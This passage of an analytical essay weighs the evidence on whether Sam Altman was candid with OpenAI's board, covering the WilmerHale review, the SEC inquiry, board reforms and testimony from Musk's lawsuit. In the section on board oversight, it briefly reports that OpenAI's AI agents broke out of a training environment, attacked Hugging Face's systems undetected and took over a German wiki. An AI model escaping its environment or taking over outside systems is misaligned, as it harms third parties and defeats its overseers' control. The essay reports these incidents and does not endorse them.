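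The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each incident is only 1.2 times as likely when the executive is dishonest, five of them raise the suspicion to just 22%. If the incidents share an innocent cause, such as forgetfulness, five may count for no more than two independent ones, which would raise the suspicion to only 31%.

Haste could easily explain Altman's silence about ChatGPT and the fund, since he was in a hurry both times and may have thought of the board as an afterthought. It is a worse explanation for false statements about safety checks or about what McCauley wanted. Toner's argument therefore depends mostly on those two charges, for which the public had the least evidence in 2024.

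Toner also described failures without saying how often Altman had kept the board properly informed. McCauley had been a director since November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice, and Toner since 2021. Altman must have told them hundreds of things in that time, and any chief executive would have got some of them wrong. But the alleged lapses all worked in his favor, by sparing him questions or removing a critic, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have hurt him. That pattern suggests the lapses were deliberate but doesn't establish it, because directors compiling a case against someone are unlikely to remember the mistakes that hurt him.

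The weakest part of the interview was Toner's attempt to extend the pattern back to Altman's earlier jobs. She said that Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI, that Y Combinator told him to choose one, and that he agreed to leave. Nothing in Graham's account concerns Altman's honesty. Hartree called Toner's claim false, while some of his readers thought that an ultimatum from people who can dismiss you is close to being fired.

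Toner also cited a report that senior employees at Altman's first company, Loopt, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". This accusation is more relevant, but it came from anonymous people more than a decade later, and Loopt's board had kept him. Toner's overstatement about Y Combinator is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the charges that depended on her memory alone.

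Hartree was sympathetic in principle to the argument from a pattern, but he found much of what Toner offered too ambiguous and said he would be more persuaded by "lots of solid evidence of medium-grade misconduct". He came away from the interview thinking slightly better of Altman. That was defensible for an outsider in mid-2024, if a little harsh on Toner, since he gave her errors more weight than her firsthand testimony.

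The directors had heard Altman's explanations themselves and could judge whether they held up. Toner said they had also tried to fix the problem with better "structures, processes" before they considered firing him. Their case would have been much easier to make if he had broken a written rule about what he must report, but no former director has produced such a rule.

The directors did not need to be certain that Altman was misleading them. A board that thinks its chief executive is 60% likely to be misleading it can't do its job properly and may reasonably replace him. Publicly calling him a liar would require much better evidence, and the directors chose a phrase that criticized his candor without going that far. If Toner was right about the fund, Altman had failed to tell the board at least two things it would have wanted to know. That is enough to make "not consistently candid" true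 in its mildest sense, though most readers in November 2023 took it in a much harsher one.

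## What did the WilmerHale review find, and how far can it be relied on?

The deal that brought Altman back in November 2023 left the question of his candor to an outside investigation. The departing directors demanded one as a condition of leaving, according to Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker and discussed the results in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Altman agreed to it to get his job back, Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) reported. The law firm WilmerHale spent three months on the review. OpenAI published only a short summary, which supports parts of both sides' accounts but does not answer the main question, whether Altman had misled the board.

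### Who ran the review

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, two of the new board's three members, oversaw the review. They interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The third member, Adam D'Angelo, presumably did not help oversee the review because he had voted to fire Altman and was an obvious witness.

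WilmerHale was a credible choice because it had investigated the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom. It was also under some pressure. Three days before OpenAI announced the hiring, university presidents the firm had advised gave widely criticized testimony to Congress about campus antisemitism. A law firm adviser told Bloomberg Law that people had questioned WilmerHale's advice, but that its experience was still "worth a lot" to clients.

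Farrow described Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman had helped to install. That is fair, since the new board's membership was part of the deal for his return, but the prior board had agreed to both and had considered Taylor for a seat before it fired Altman.

Taylor's and Summers's incentives are a bigger worry. They had just taken over a company that had nearly lost its whole staff because the board had fired Altman. If they had announced that he lied to the board, they would have had to fire him again or explain why they were keeping him. HuffPost noted that Taylor also ran a startup, Sierra, whose chatbots relied partly on OpenAI's technology. Taylor and Summers therefore had reason to prefer a mild conclusion, but none of this shows that either of them interfered with the lawyers.

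The special committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 and announced the results on 8 March 2024. By OpenAI's account, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, executives and other witnesses. They looked at the problems people had raised with the prior board and at further issues they found themselves. These figures suggest a serious effort, but they don't show what the lawyers asked or whom they didn't interview.

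### What the lawyers concluded

WilmerHale found that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The directors had written that they fired Altman because he was not consistently candid with them, and the lawyers agreed that this was their reason. That counts against most of the theories of November 2023, such as that the board acted because of a frightening discovery or D'Angelo's business rivalry, because in those theories the official reason was a pretext.

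The WilmerHale review does not establish that Altman misled anyone. An investigator can confirm that a board really believed its chief executive had misled people without checking whether that belief was true.

The use of the word "accurately" without any correction is some evidence that WilmerHale did not think the charge against Altman was baseless. The directors had stated as a fact that he lacked candor, and lawyers who thought this baseless would have been careless to call the statement accurate without adding that the directors were mistaken. OpenAI would also have wanted to publish that correction, since it would have cleared its chief executive. But WilmerHale might have chosen the word "rationales" to avoid giving an opinion on whether the charge was true.

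The lawyers traced the firing to a broken relationship and a "loss of trust" between Altman and the directors. Like Brad Lightcap's memo to staff, this wording leaves open who was at fault. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he deceives them, or because they misread someone who is honest but disorganized. OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust, as Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* on the day of the announcement.

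WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the firing to "mitigate internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. That expectation fits Toner's later account of complaints from two executives, but it is slightly at odds with the finding about the statement, because the directors wrote there only about Altman's communications with the board. If they also hoped to fix problems with how he managed people, they left out one of their reasons.

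WilmerHale's sharpest criticism of the prior board was about its process. The firm found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the board's claim to have completed a "deliberative review process", unless that meant only that the four directors had discussed the matter at length.

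There is little reason to doubt this finding, because Sutskever said under oath that the process had been rushed and the directors have admitted that they hid their plans from Altman. But the directors could still have reached the right decision through an unfair process. WilmerHale had just carried out a full inquiry, so it was in a good position to judge whether one would have confirmed their suspicions, but OpenAI published nothing on that question.

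### "Did not mandate removal"

The lawyers concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut took this to mean the board should not have fired him, and many other readers probably did too.

WilmerHale did not go that far. There is a large gap between conduct for which a board must fire someone and conduct for which it shouldn't. Suppose a school's rules allow the head to expel pupils who cheat in exams but don't require it. The head could reasonably expel a pupil who cheats or let them stay.

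The review found that the board acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but both findings could be true whether his conduct was trivial or quite serious. The bylaws let the directors fire a chief executive without cause, so they would have been within their discretion even if Altman had been perfectly candid. It is also hard to think of conduct, short of a serious crime, that would leave a board no choice but to fire him.

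Still, the finding slightly favors Altman. If the lawyers had found clear proof that he repeatedly lied to directors about important matters, "did not mandate removal" would be a strangely mild conclusion, and Taylor and Summers would have taken a big risk by declaring their "full confidence" in him.

Taylor also announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That board included D'Angelo, one of the four who had fired Altman less than four months earlier. His endorsement is better evidence for Altman than most of what WilmerHale found. But D'Angelo may have reasoned, as Sutskever did in November, that OpenAI could not survive without Altman, whether or not Altman was candid. It is also unclear how much D'Angelo knew about the review, because OpenAI described WilmerHale as briefing only the special committee.

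Toner and McCauley responded the same day in a joint statement, saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, and that they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. In an Economist essay that May, they complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had not released the investigation report. They argued that removing Altman was right, but not that his conduct had mandated it.

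That is consistent with everything WilmerHale found. The former directors and the lawyers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether firing Altman was wise. Taylor and Summers nevertheless wrote as if the review had refuted the former directors.

### Did safety play no part?

According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". WilmerHale also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This agrees with what Emmett Shear had said when he took over and with Toner's denial that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down.

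Yet Toner and McCauley later complained that Altman had undermined the board's oversight of safety processes, and Toner said he had given directors inaccurate information about those processes. Farrow has since said, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that people alleged Altman had deceived some directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the deployment safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

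These complaints don't necessarily contradict WilmerHale. A landlord might fire a building manager for saying that the fire alarms had passed an inspection that never took place, even if the alarms work. Similarly, OpenAI's directors could have thought that its products were safe enough and still have fired Altman because they couldn't rely on what he told them about safety.

But the landlord minds the false answer so much because fires kill people, so it would be odd to say that safety had nothing to do with the firing. The same is true of a board whose main job was to make sure that powerful AI benefited humanity. WilmerHale's finding is best read narrowly, as ruling out a dispute over whether a particular product was dangerous. It gives no reason to think that the lawyers investigated the complaints about safety information and found them false.

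The finding about OpenAI's finances does not cover whether Altman should have told the board that he legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. His ownership became public during WilmerHale's review, so the lawyers almost certainly knew about it, but OpenAI did not mention the fund in its summary of the review.

Each item on the list is something that did not motivate the firing, but ruling out a motive is different from examining the item itself. If a board fired its chief executive without ever considering the company's statements to investors, those statements would not be a motive, even if some of them were false.

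### The missing report

In April 2026, Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had not written a report. Farrow told The Verge they had confirmed that the lawyers delivered their findings only in oral briefings. Tech Brew also noted in its account of the investigation that there was no written report. For the previous two years, most people had assumed that a report existed and that OpenAI was keeping it private. Toner and McCauley seem to have assumed so too, since they complained that OpenAI had not released it.

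Farrow compared the OpenAI review with WilmerHale's inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long. He said OpenAI released only a press release of about 800 words, which many of the legal experts he consulted found extraordinary. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that had collapsed in huge accounting frauds, costing their shareholders billions, while OpenAI was a private company whose board had fallen out with its chief executive.

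Lawyers also have respectable reasons to report orally. By March 2024 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI and a federal regulator had subpoenaed it. Opponents in a lawsuit will try to obtain any written report, and a company that shows part of its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep the rest confidential. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published.

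Such reasons might justify keeping a report secret or making it short, but they are less convincing as reasons to write nothing down for the board. Without a report, outsiders cannot check the summary against the lawyers' findings, even if a court or a future board wanted to let them. Zvi relates in *OpenAI #16* that many current and former employees told The New Yorker they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed.

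Critics also think the investigation was too narrow. In Zvi's reading of the New Yorker article, it focused on whether Altman had done anything criminal and dropped the broader look at his past conduct that the departing directors had been promised. Zvi's description of the review as "mostly fake" is too strong, because the review criticized the prior board's process but also confirmed its stated reasons and its right to fire Altman. Taylor and Summers could have left out the line about the statement's accuracy if they had wanted a whitewash.

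OpenAI described a much broader review than the critics did. It said that the special committee gave WilmerHale the "resources and authority" for a comprehensive review, and that many employees and directors cooperated. Taylor and Summers have also defended the work as thorough. Both descriptions could be partly true if the lawyers collected a lot of material about Altman's management but judged it against a standard that only very serious misconduct would meet. A written report would probably have settled this.

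Accounts differ on who heard the findings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow thought Altman's claim appeared to be untrue but said Altman might have been misinformed. If the unnamed person is right and only Taylor and Summers heard the briefings, Taylor has been the only director with firsthand knowledge of them since Summers left the board in November 2025.

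Some of the findings are therefore more reliable than others. Those that were inconvenient for OpenAI's new leadership, such as the finding that the board's statement was accurate, are fairly reliable because the special committee had no reason to invent them. The criticisms of the prior board's haste are also fairly reliable, because other witnesses have confirmed them. The judgment that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is less reliable, because it is the one most favorable to the people who published it, and very few people know what conduct the lawyers had in mind.

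### The SEC inquiry

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, was looking at some of the same events. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. According to Bloomberg Government, the SEC had subpoenaed the company in December, had asked senior officials to preserve internal documents, and was studying Altman's internal communications. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the Journal's report, SEC officials in New York were handling the case and had also sought records from current and former directors.

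The SEC can pursue fraud at private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI's directors had accused Altman only of a lack of candor with the board, but a regulator who reads that will naturally wonder what he told investors. FOX Business' *SEC reportedly investigating OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s communications* noted that some of the Journal's sources called the investigation a predictable response to the board's accusation. The inquiry's existence is therefore weak evidence against Altman, since the board's statement alone could have prompted it.

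WilmerHale found that concerns about statements to investors had not caused Altman's firing. That finding does not settle whether the statements were accurate, so the review did not clear him on this point either, though some readers may have thought it did.

No outcome of the inquiry has become public. The SEC often drops investigations without announcing it, so after more than two years the most likely explanation is that it found too little to bring a case or decided the matter wasn't worth pursuing. Either would be mildly good news for Altman but wouldn't show that he had been candid with his board.

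In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares to the public (Grinstein 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*), which gave the SEC another reason to examine its disclosures. Companies going public must tell investors about legal proceedings that could seriously affect them, so the prospectus might reveal more about the inquiry.

Farrow also pointed out that shareholders of a Delaware corporation can demand some of its internal documents under a provision called Section 220, and might use it to ask about the WilmerHale review. But if the lawyers never wrote down their findings, shareholders may get little more than meeting minutes.

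### Is the board better informed now?

Along with the review, the board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and new committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also elected three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his board seat the same day.

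The anonymous hotline was the most relevant change, because a board that depends on its chief executive for information needs another way to hear about problems. Had the hotline existed in 2023, the board might have heard that year's complaints earlier and from more people.

OpenAI's exit agreements must have hurt the hotline's early credibility. Departing employees who criticized the company could lose all the equity they had already earned, as Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, complained in a 2024 letter to Altman. OpenAI gave up the practice in May 2024, after reporters exposed it. The clauses covered public criticism, not calls to a hotline, but employees who knew about them might well have hesitated to trust any promise of protection.

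A dispute in autumn 2026 raised the same worry. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They said that they had acted within the company's norms and that OpenAI's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni had been discussing part of his work with board members and senior executives.

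It is too early to say who was right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the policy lawyer Charlie Bullock, who explained that California law protects employees who report problems to the government or inside their own company, but not those who take them to private outsiders. A report to OpenAI's hotline would therefore be protected, but employees deciding whether to call it may not see the distinction as clearly as a lawyer would.

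The conflict-of-interest policy has come under closer scrutiny. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May 2026 asking for OpenAI's procedures for identifying and preventing conflicts. Campaigners listed examples that autumn in *OpenAI Report Card*. By their count, Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. They also cite OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares.

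Nothing in the campaigners' list shows that Altman hid these stakes from the board, which makes them different from the complaint about the Startup Fund. A director who knows about a colleague's investment can ask him to stay out of related decisions. But several of the people who should be checking Altman have interests of their own, including Taylor, whose company Sierra is an OpenAI partner.

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that still controls the company, has also grown and now has 11 directors. Nine of them also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in its agreement with California's attorney general. The larger board makes it harder for a few directors to take control, or for four of them to act without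 warning the others. But because the boards overlap, most directors depend on the same managers for information in both roles.

The agreement also requires the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. This is an improvement on 2023, when the directors apparently struggled to find out whether OpenAI was following its own safety procedures. Critics doubt that a handful of part-time directors can keep up with the company, and an incident in 2026 gives that doubt some support. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a training environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had detected this, so Altman could not have told the board about it.

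In another case, according to Nolan, the company knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki months before outside researchers revealed it. It is not clear whether the directors knew before the public did, which would be a much better test of the reforms than the number of committees.

Taylor and Summers vouched for Altman in 2024 after working with him for six months. By April 2026, Farrow said, Altman's trustworthiness was again a subject of "active concern" within the board. Some directors told The New Yorker that doubts about the WilmerHale review could lead to what one of them called "a need for another investigation".

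## What did internal memos and sworn testimony add?

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony from people who had until then said little about Altman in public or spoken only through lawyers. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the company's charitable purpose for their own gain, and his lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted. In January 2026 reporters were able to read thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, as Heath reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury heard from all five that May, in person or on video.

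Sworn testimony is better evidence than a podcast or an anonymous quote, because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution and the other side's lawyers can question them. But the lawyers chose the topics to suit their case. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look like a liar, OpenAI's wanted the prior board to look careless, and both had some success.

### The Sutskever memos

Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025, parts of which are public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He testified that he had been talking to the three outside directors about Altman's conduct, and that one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page document of screenshots and commentary. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other.

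Those 52 pages are about Altman alone. Sutskever wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not yet obtained when they questioned Sutskever. Reports of the memos' length differ, probably because some people count both memos together.

When Sutskever sent the memo, he thought the right response was "termination". He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial he said he had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His lack of neutrality doesn't make his evidence false, but the directors were reading a case against Altman, and nobody had prepared one in his defense.

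Much of that case had little to do with what Altman told the board. In the passages that lawyers reviewed at the deposition, Sutskever mostly described how Altman dealt with his executives. One section was about "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman feedback. In another, Sutskever faulted him for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of Dario Amodei, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. (Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic.) Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright, but that is a complaint about indecision, which need not involve deception.

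"Most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. She also told Sutskever stories that he passed on without checking. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", such as creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Lightcap had told this to Murati, who told Sutskever, who told the directors. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Paul Graham has given a very different account of the departure.

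Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He himself had not spoken to several of the people he named. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

He seems to have regretted this. He told the lawyer he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view.

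Sutskever did have some firsthand knowledge. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", so he didn't rely on Murati for this claim. But he was also a party to the dispute, since he believed Altman was pitting Pachocki against him, and people in that position may mistake a vague reassurance for a promise.

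Sutskever's financial interests make his testimony a little more believable. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion and that he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those interests gave him no reason to tell a jury that OpenAI's chief executive is a liar. On the other hand, he now runs a competing company, and he may not want to admit that he helped fire a colleague on thin evidence.

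### What The New Yorker's reporters found

Farrow and Marantz read Sutskever's memos and spoke to more than a hundred people connected with Altman for their New Yorker article of April 2026, looking for what had convinced Sutskever. Marantz told WNYC Studios that there was "not one smoking gun", only an accumulation of small incidents that led people like Sutskever to think they could not trust Altman with the technology.

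This fits what the former directors had been saying since 2023. It also suggests that they weren't hiding one terrible secret, since two investigative reporters with a year to work on the story would presumably have led with it if it had been in the memos.

Some of the incidents were trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman had apparently claimed to have been a champion table tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst players in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke. Farrow mentioned it to show how wide-ranging the complaints were, but it is also a reason to treat them with caution, because people who have decided that a colleague is a liar may start to remember his jokes as lies.

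The reporters also used older notes that Amodei had kept on Altman, and their article described the combined material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei is a useful source because he left OpenAI years before Sutskever compiled his memos, so he was not repeating them, but he is also one of Altman's fiercest competitors.

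In an episode Farrow described on the radio, Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela into a room and accused them of working against him. He said another executive had told him so. They brought in the executive, who denied saying it, and Altman then denied having claimed it.

Farrow's view of Altman was milder than that of many people he interviewed. He thought Altman tended to tell people what they wanted to hear but wasn't especially Machiavellian. Farrow also concluded that rivals had been spreading false and damaging rumors about Altman's private life. That should reassure readers that the reporters did not print whatever they heard, but it also means that some of their hundred sources had probably been hearing stories from Altman's enemies for years.

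### Did Altman misstate safety approvals?

The disputes about safety approvals matter more than most of this material, because in these cases somebody could check what Altman had said.

Keach Hagey reported that in late 2022 Altman told the directors a safety panel had approved several contested features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved all of them. This is presumably part of what she meant in 2024 when she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

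This is the safety allegation that best fits the wording of the statement, because the false information went directly to the board and concerned something it was supposed to oversee. Altman may have made an honest mistake. The company was busy, the review process was new, and he could have confused features the panel had discussed with features it had approved. The minutes of the meeting and the panel's records would help show whether he did.

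TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the "red flags" that led to Altman's firing. By Hagey's account, Microsoft had tested an early version there without the safety panel's approval, and the directors heard about it from an employee, not from Altman. If that is right, it is a clearer failure of candor than the launch of ChatGPT. Altman could reasonably have thought the board would not care about a low-key research preview, but it is hard to see how he could have thought the same about a breach of the company's own safety procedure.

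The best-documented dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No." Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing".

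Sutskever gave the episode its own section in his memo, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". But he had not spoken to Kwon, and all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He also admitted that he didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, though he said he had thought he knew at the time.

The memo adds almost nothing to Murati's testimony except a date. It shows that she was making the same complaint in autumn 2023, well before Musk sued and before she had a company competing with OpenAI, so she can't have invented the story for the trial.

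Murati also said she made sure the model went through the safety board, to be safe. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and asked David Schizer, his expert on nonprofits, to assume that this was true. If Murati is right, Molo was wrong about the review, which OpenAI did carry out because she didn't take Altman's word for it.

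It is harder to say whether Altman lied to Murati. He might have had a loose conversation with Kwon and believed what he wanted to believe. Lawyers often qualify their answers, and a chief executive in a hurry may forget the qualifications. Murati's "no" shows that she thought the statement was false, but not that Altman knew it was. He also made it to an executive, not the board, so the episode supports the directors' charge only indirectly, by giving them a reason to doubt what he told them about safety.

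This story resembles two others. Altman reportedly cited Kwon to Murati, McCauley to his fellow directors, and an unnamed executive to the Amodeis, and each time the person he cited denied having said it. The three stories come from different people and span several years, and each alleged misquotation favored Altman, which would be odd if they were all honest mistakes. Still, anyone can misquote a colleague, and nobody keeps a record of the times Altman quoted people correctly.

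### Toner and McCauley under oath

The two former directors mostly repeated under oath what they had already said in public. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

She added that she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". In her view, it showed that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", Robertson and colleagues reported. This claim is more modest and more plausible than an accusation that he hid the launch. It is also closer to the literal meaning of "not consistently candid".

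McCauley explained why the board took this so seriously. OpenAI's structure was supposed to let the directors resist pressure from investors, but that worked only if the company's leaders kept them informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, though she was relaying what others had told her.

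Shivon Zilis, who left the board in March 2023, gave what may be the most useful new evidence about ChatGPT. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". If so, Altman knew by early 2023 that the directors expected to be told about such things. He can say that nobody had told him to report the ChatGPT launch in advance, but that wouldn't excuse anything he failed to mention afterwards, including his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund.

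Zilis had nothing to do with the memos or the firing. She is not a neutral witness, because she is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies. OpenAI's lawyer mocked her in court for remembering messages that she had said in her deposition she couldn't recall. But her evidence on this point agrees with Toner's and McCauley's, and Altman has never claimed that the directors were happy about how they found out.

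OpenAI's lawyers also tried to show that Toner was biased by bringing up her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed letting Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks were very brief, and the four directors who fired Altman had already voted by then. The talks might suggest that Toner preferred Anthropic's leaders to Altman, but that preference would be natural for someone who had concluded he was dishonest.

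Sutskever's testimony about Toner's research paper is less favorable to her side. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He had talked with Altman about her leaving the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea. So if Altman told the others that Sutskever wanted Toner gone, he could have been telling the truth. But the accusation is that Altman said this about McCauley. Sutskever said he did not remember the details of his conversation with Altman, so that answer neither confirms nor refutes the accusation.

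### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo's first question on cross-examination was "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* gives an approximate record of what followed. Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not told the truth. He denied lying to advance his business interests and said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. When Molo asked whether those people thought he had misled them, Altman said he couldn't answer for them.

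When Molo asked Altman whether the jury should believe his testimony, reporters in the courtroom recorded different answers. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that he said the jury should, while WIRED reported that he said this was up to the jurors. If reporters can differ over a simple answer within hours, directors and executives could easily differ over conversations from a year earlier.

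Molo then listed the four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When his own side questioned him earlier, he had said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board.

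This is a weak reply to the memos. Altman could have gone through the incidents one by one, as he had done with ChatGPT. But witnesses answer the questions they are asked, and Molo seems to have preferred insults to details. He spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge told him to move on. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, were not impressed with Molo's lawyering. Patient questioning about what Altman told the directors about each feature, and on which day, would have been much more informative.

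Altman said he had held the Startup Fund temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI, and because putting it in anyone else's name would have had "adverse tax consequences". He said he never received any money from it. This explanation is fuller than the one OpenAI gave in 2024, but it still doesn't address the directors' complaint that he had not told them he held the fund.

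Altman also confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg reported in *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo used this to challenge his 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in the company. The interest may be small, and it is relevant to his candor with the board only if the directors didn't know about it either.

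Altman has conceded more outside court. Farrow said that Altman described himself as a people pleaser and acknowledged having had some problems with it. By this explanation, he avoids conflict by agreeing with whoever he is talking to, and people who later compare what he told them conclude that he lied to one of them.

His critics describe him in much the same way. Murati testified that he told people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions, and that this continued after he came back. The explanation fits both her complaint about contradictory messages and Sutskever's about Pachocki very well. It could even explain what Altman told the directors about the safety panel, if he gave them the answer they were hoping for.

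If that is what happened, Altman is less sinister than Sutskever's memo suggests, but it is not much of a defense against the board's charge. Directors who hear only what they want to hear are badly informed whatever the motive, and the board never alleged a motive in its statement.

### Murati's two positions

Murati gave some of the most damaging testimony about Altman. When lawyers asked whether, by autumn 2023, she had found him candid, truthful and honest with her, she answered "Not always," according to Harrison Dupré. That is almost the board's phrase, "not consistently candid". But Murati had wanted him to remain chief executive and had worked to bring him back. She was afraid of "the company completely blowing up" and, as the Khaleej Times reported, pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing.

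These positions are compatible, since she objected more to how the board had acted than to its evidence. She had earlier tried to deal with the problem in a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman. In it, she complained of "constant panic" and changing priorities, and asked him to bring his concerns about her work directly to her because she didn't "want to find out from others."

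That document is good evidence that Murati's unhappiness was long-standing and sincere, but weaker evidence about Altman's honesty. In the parts that Field describes, she complained about chaos and about being left out, but did not accuse him of lying. She may have been polite because he was going to read it, or she may have come to distrust him only later.

Toner said Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and had failed to understand, "either willfully or not", that she had a pivotal role in making the decision legitimate. Toner deserves some sympathy, because she had relied on Murati's evidence and then watched her sign the employee letter. But Murati had never agreed to lead a revolt, and the directors should have found out how their main source would act after the firing before they voted for it.

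Murati's support for Altman's return is weaker evidence of his candor than it first appears, because she never withdrew her account of what he did. If anything, her support makes that account more credible, since she had no reason to exaggerate his faults while trying to save his job. She may have more reason now that she runs a competitor, but her main complaints were already in Sutskever's memo.

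### How many independent witnesses are there?

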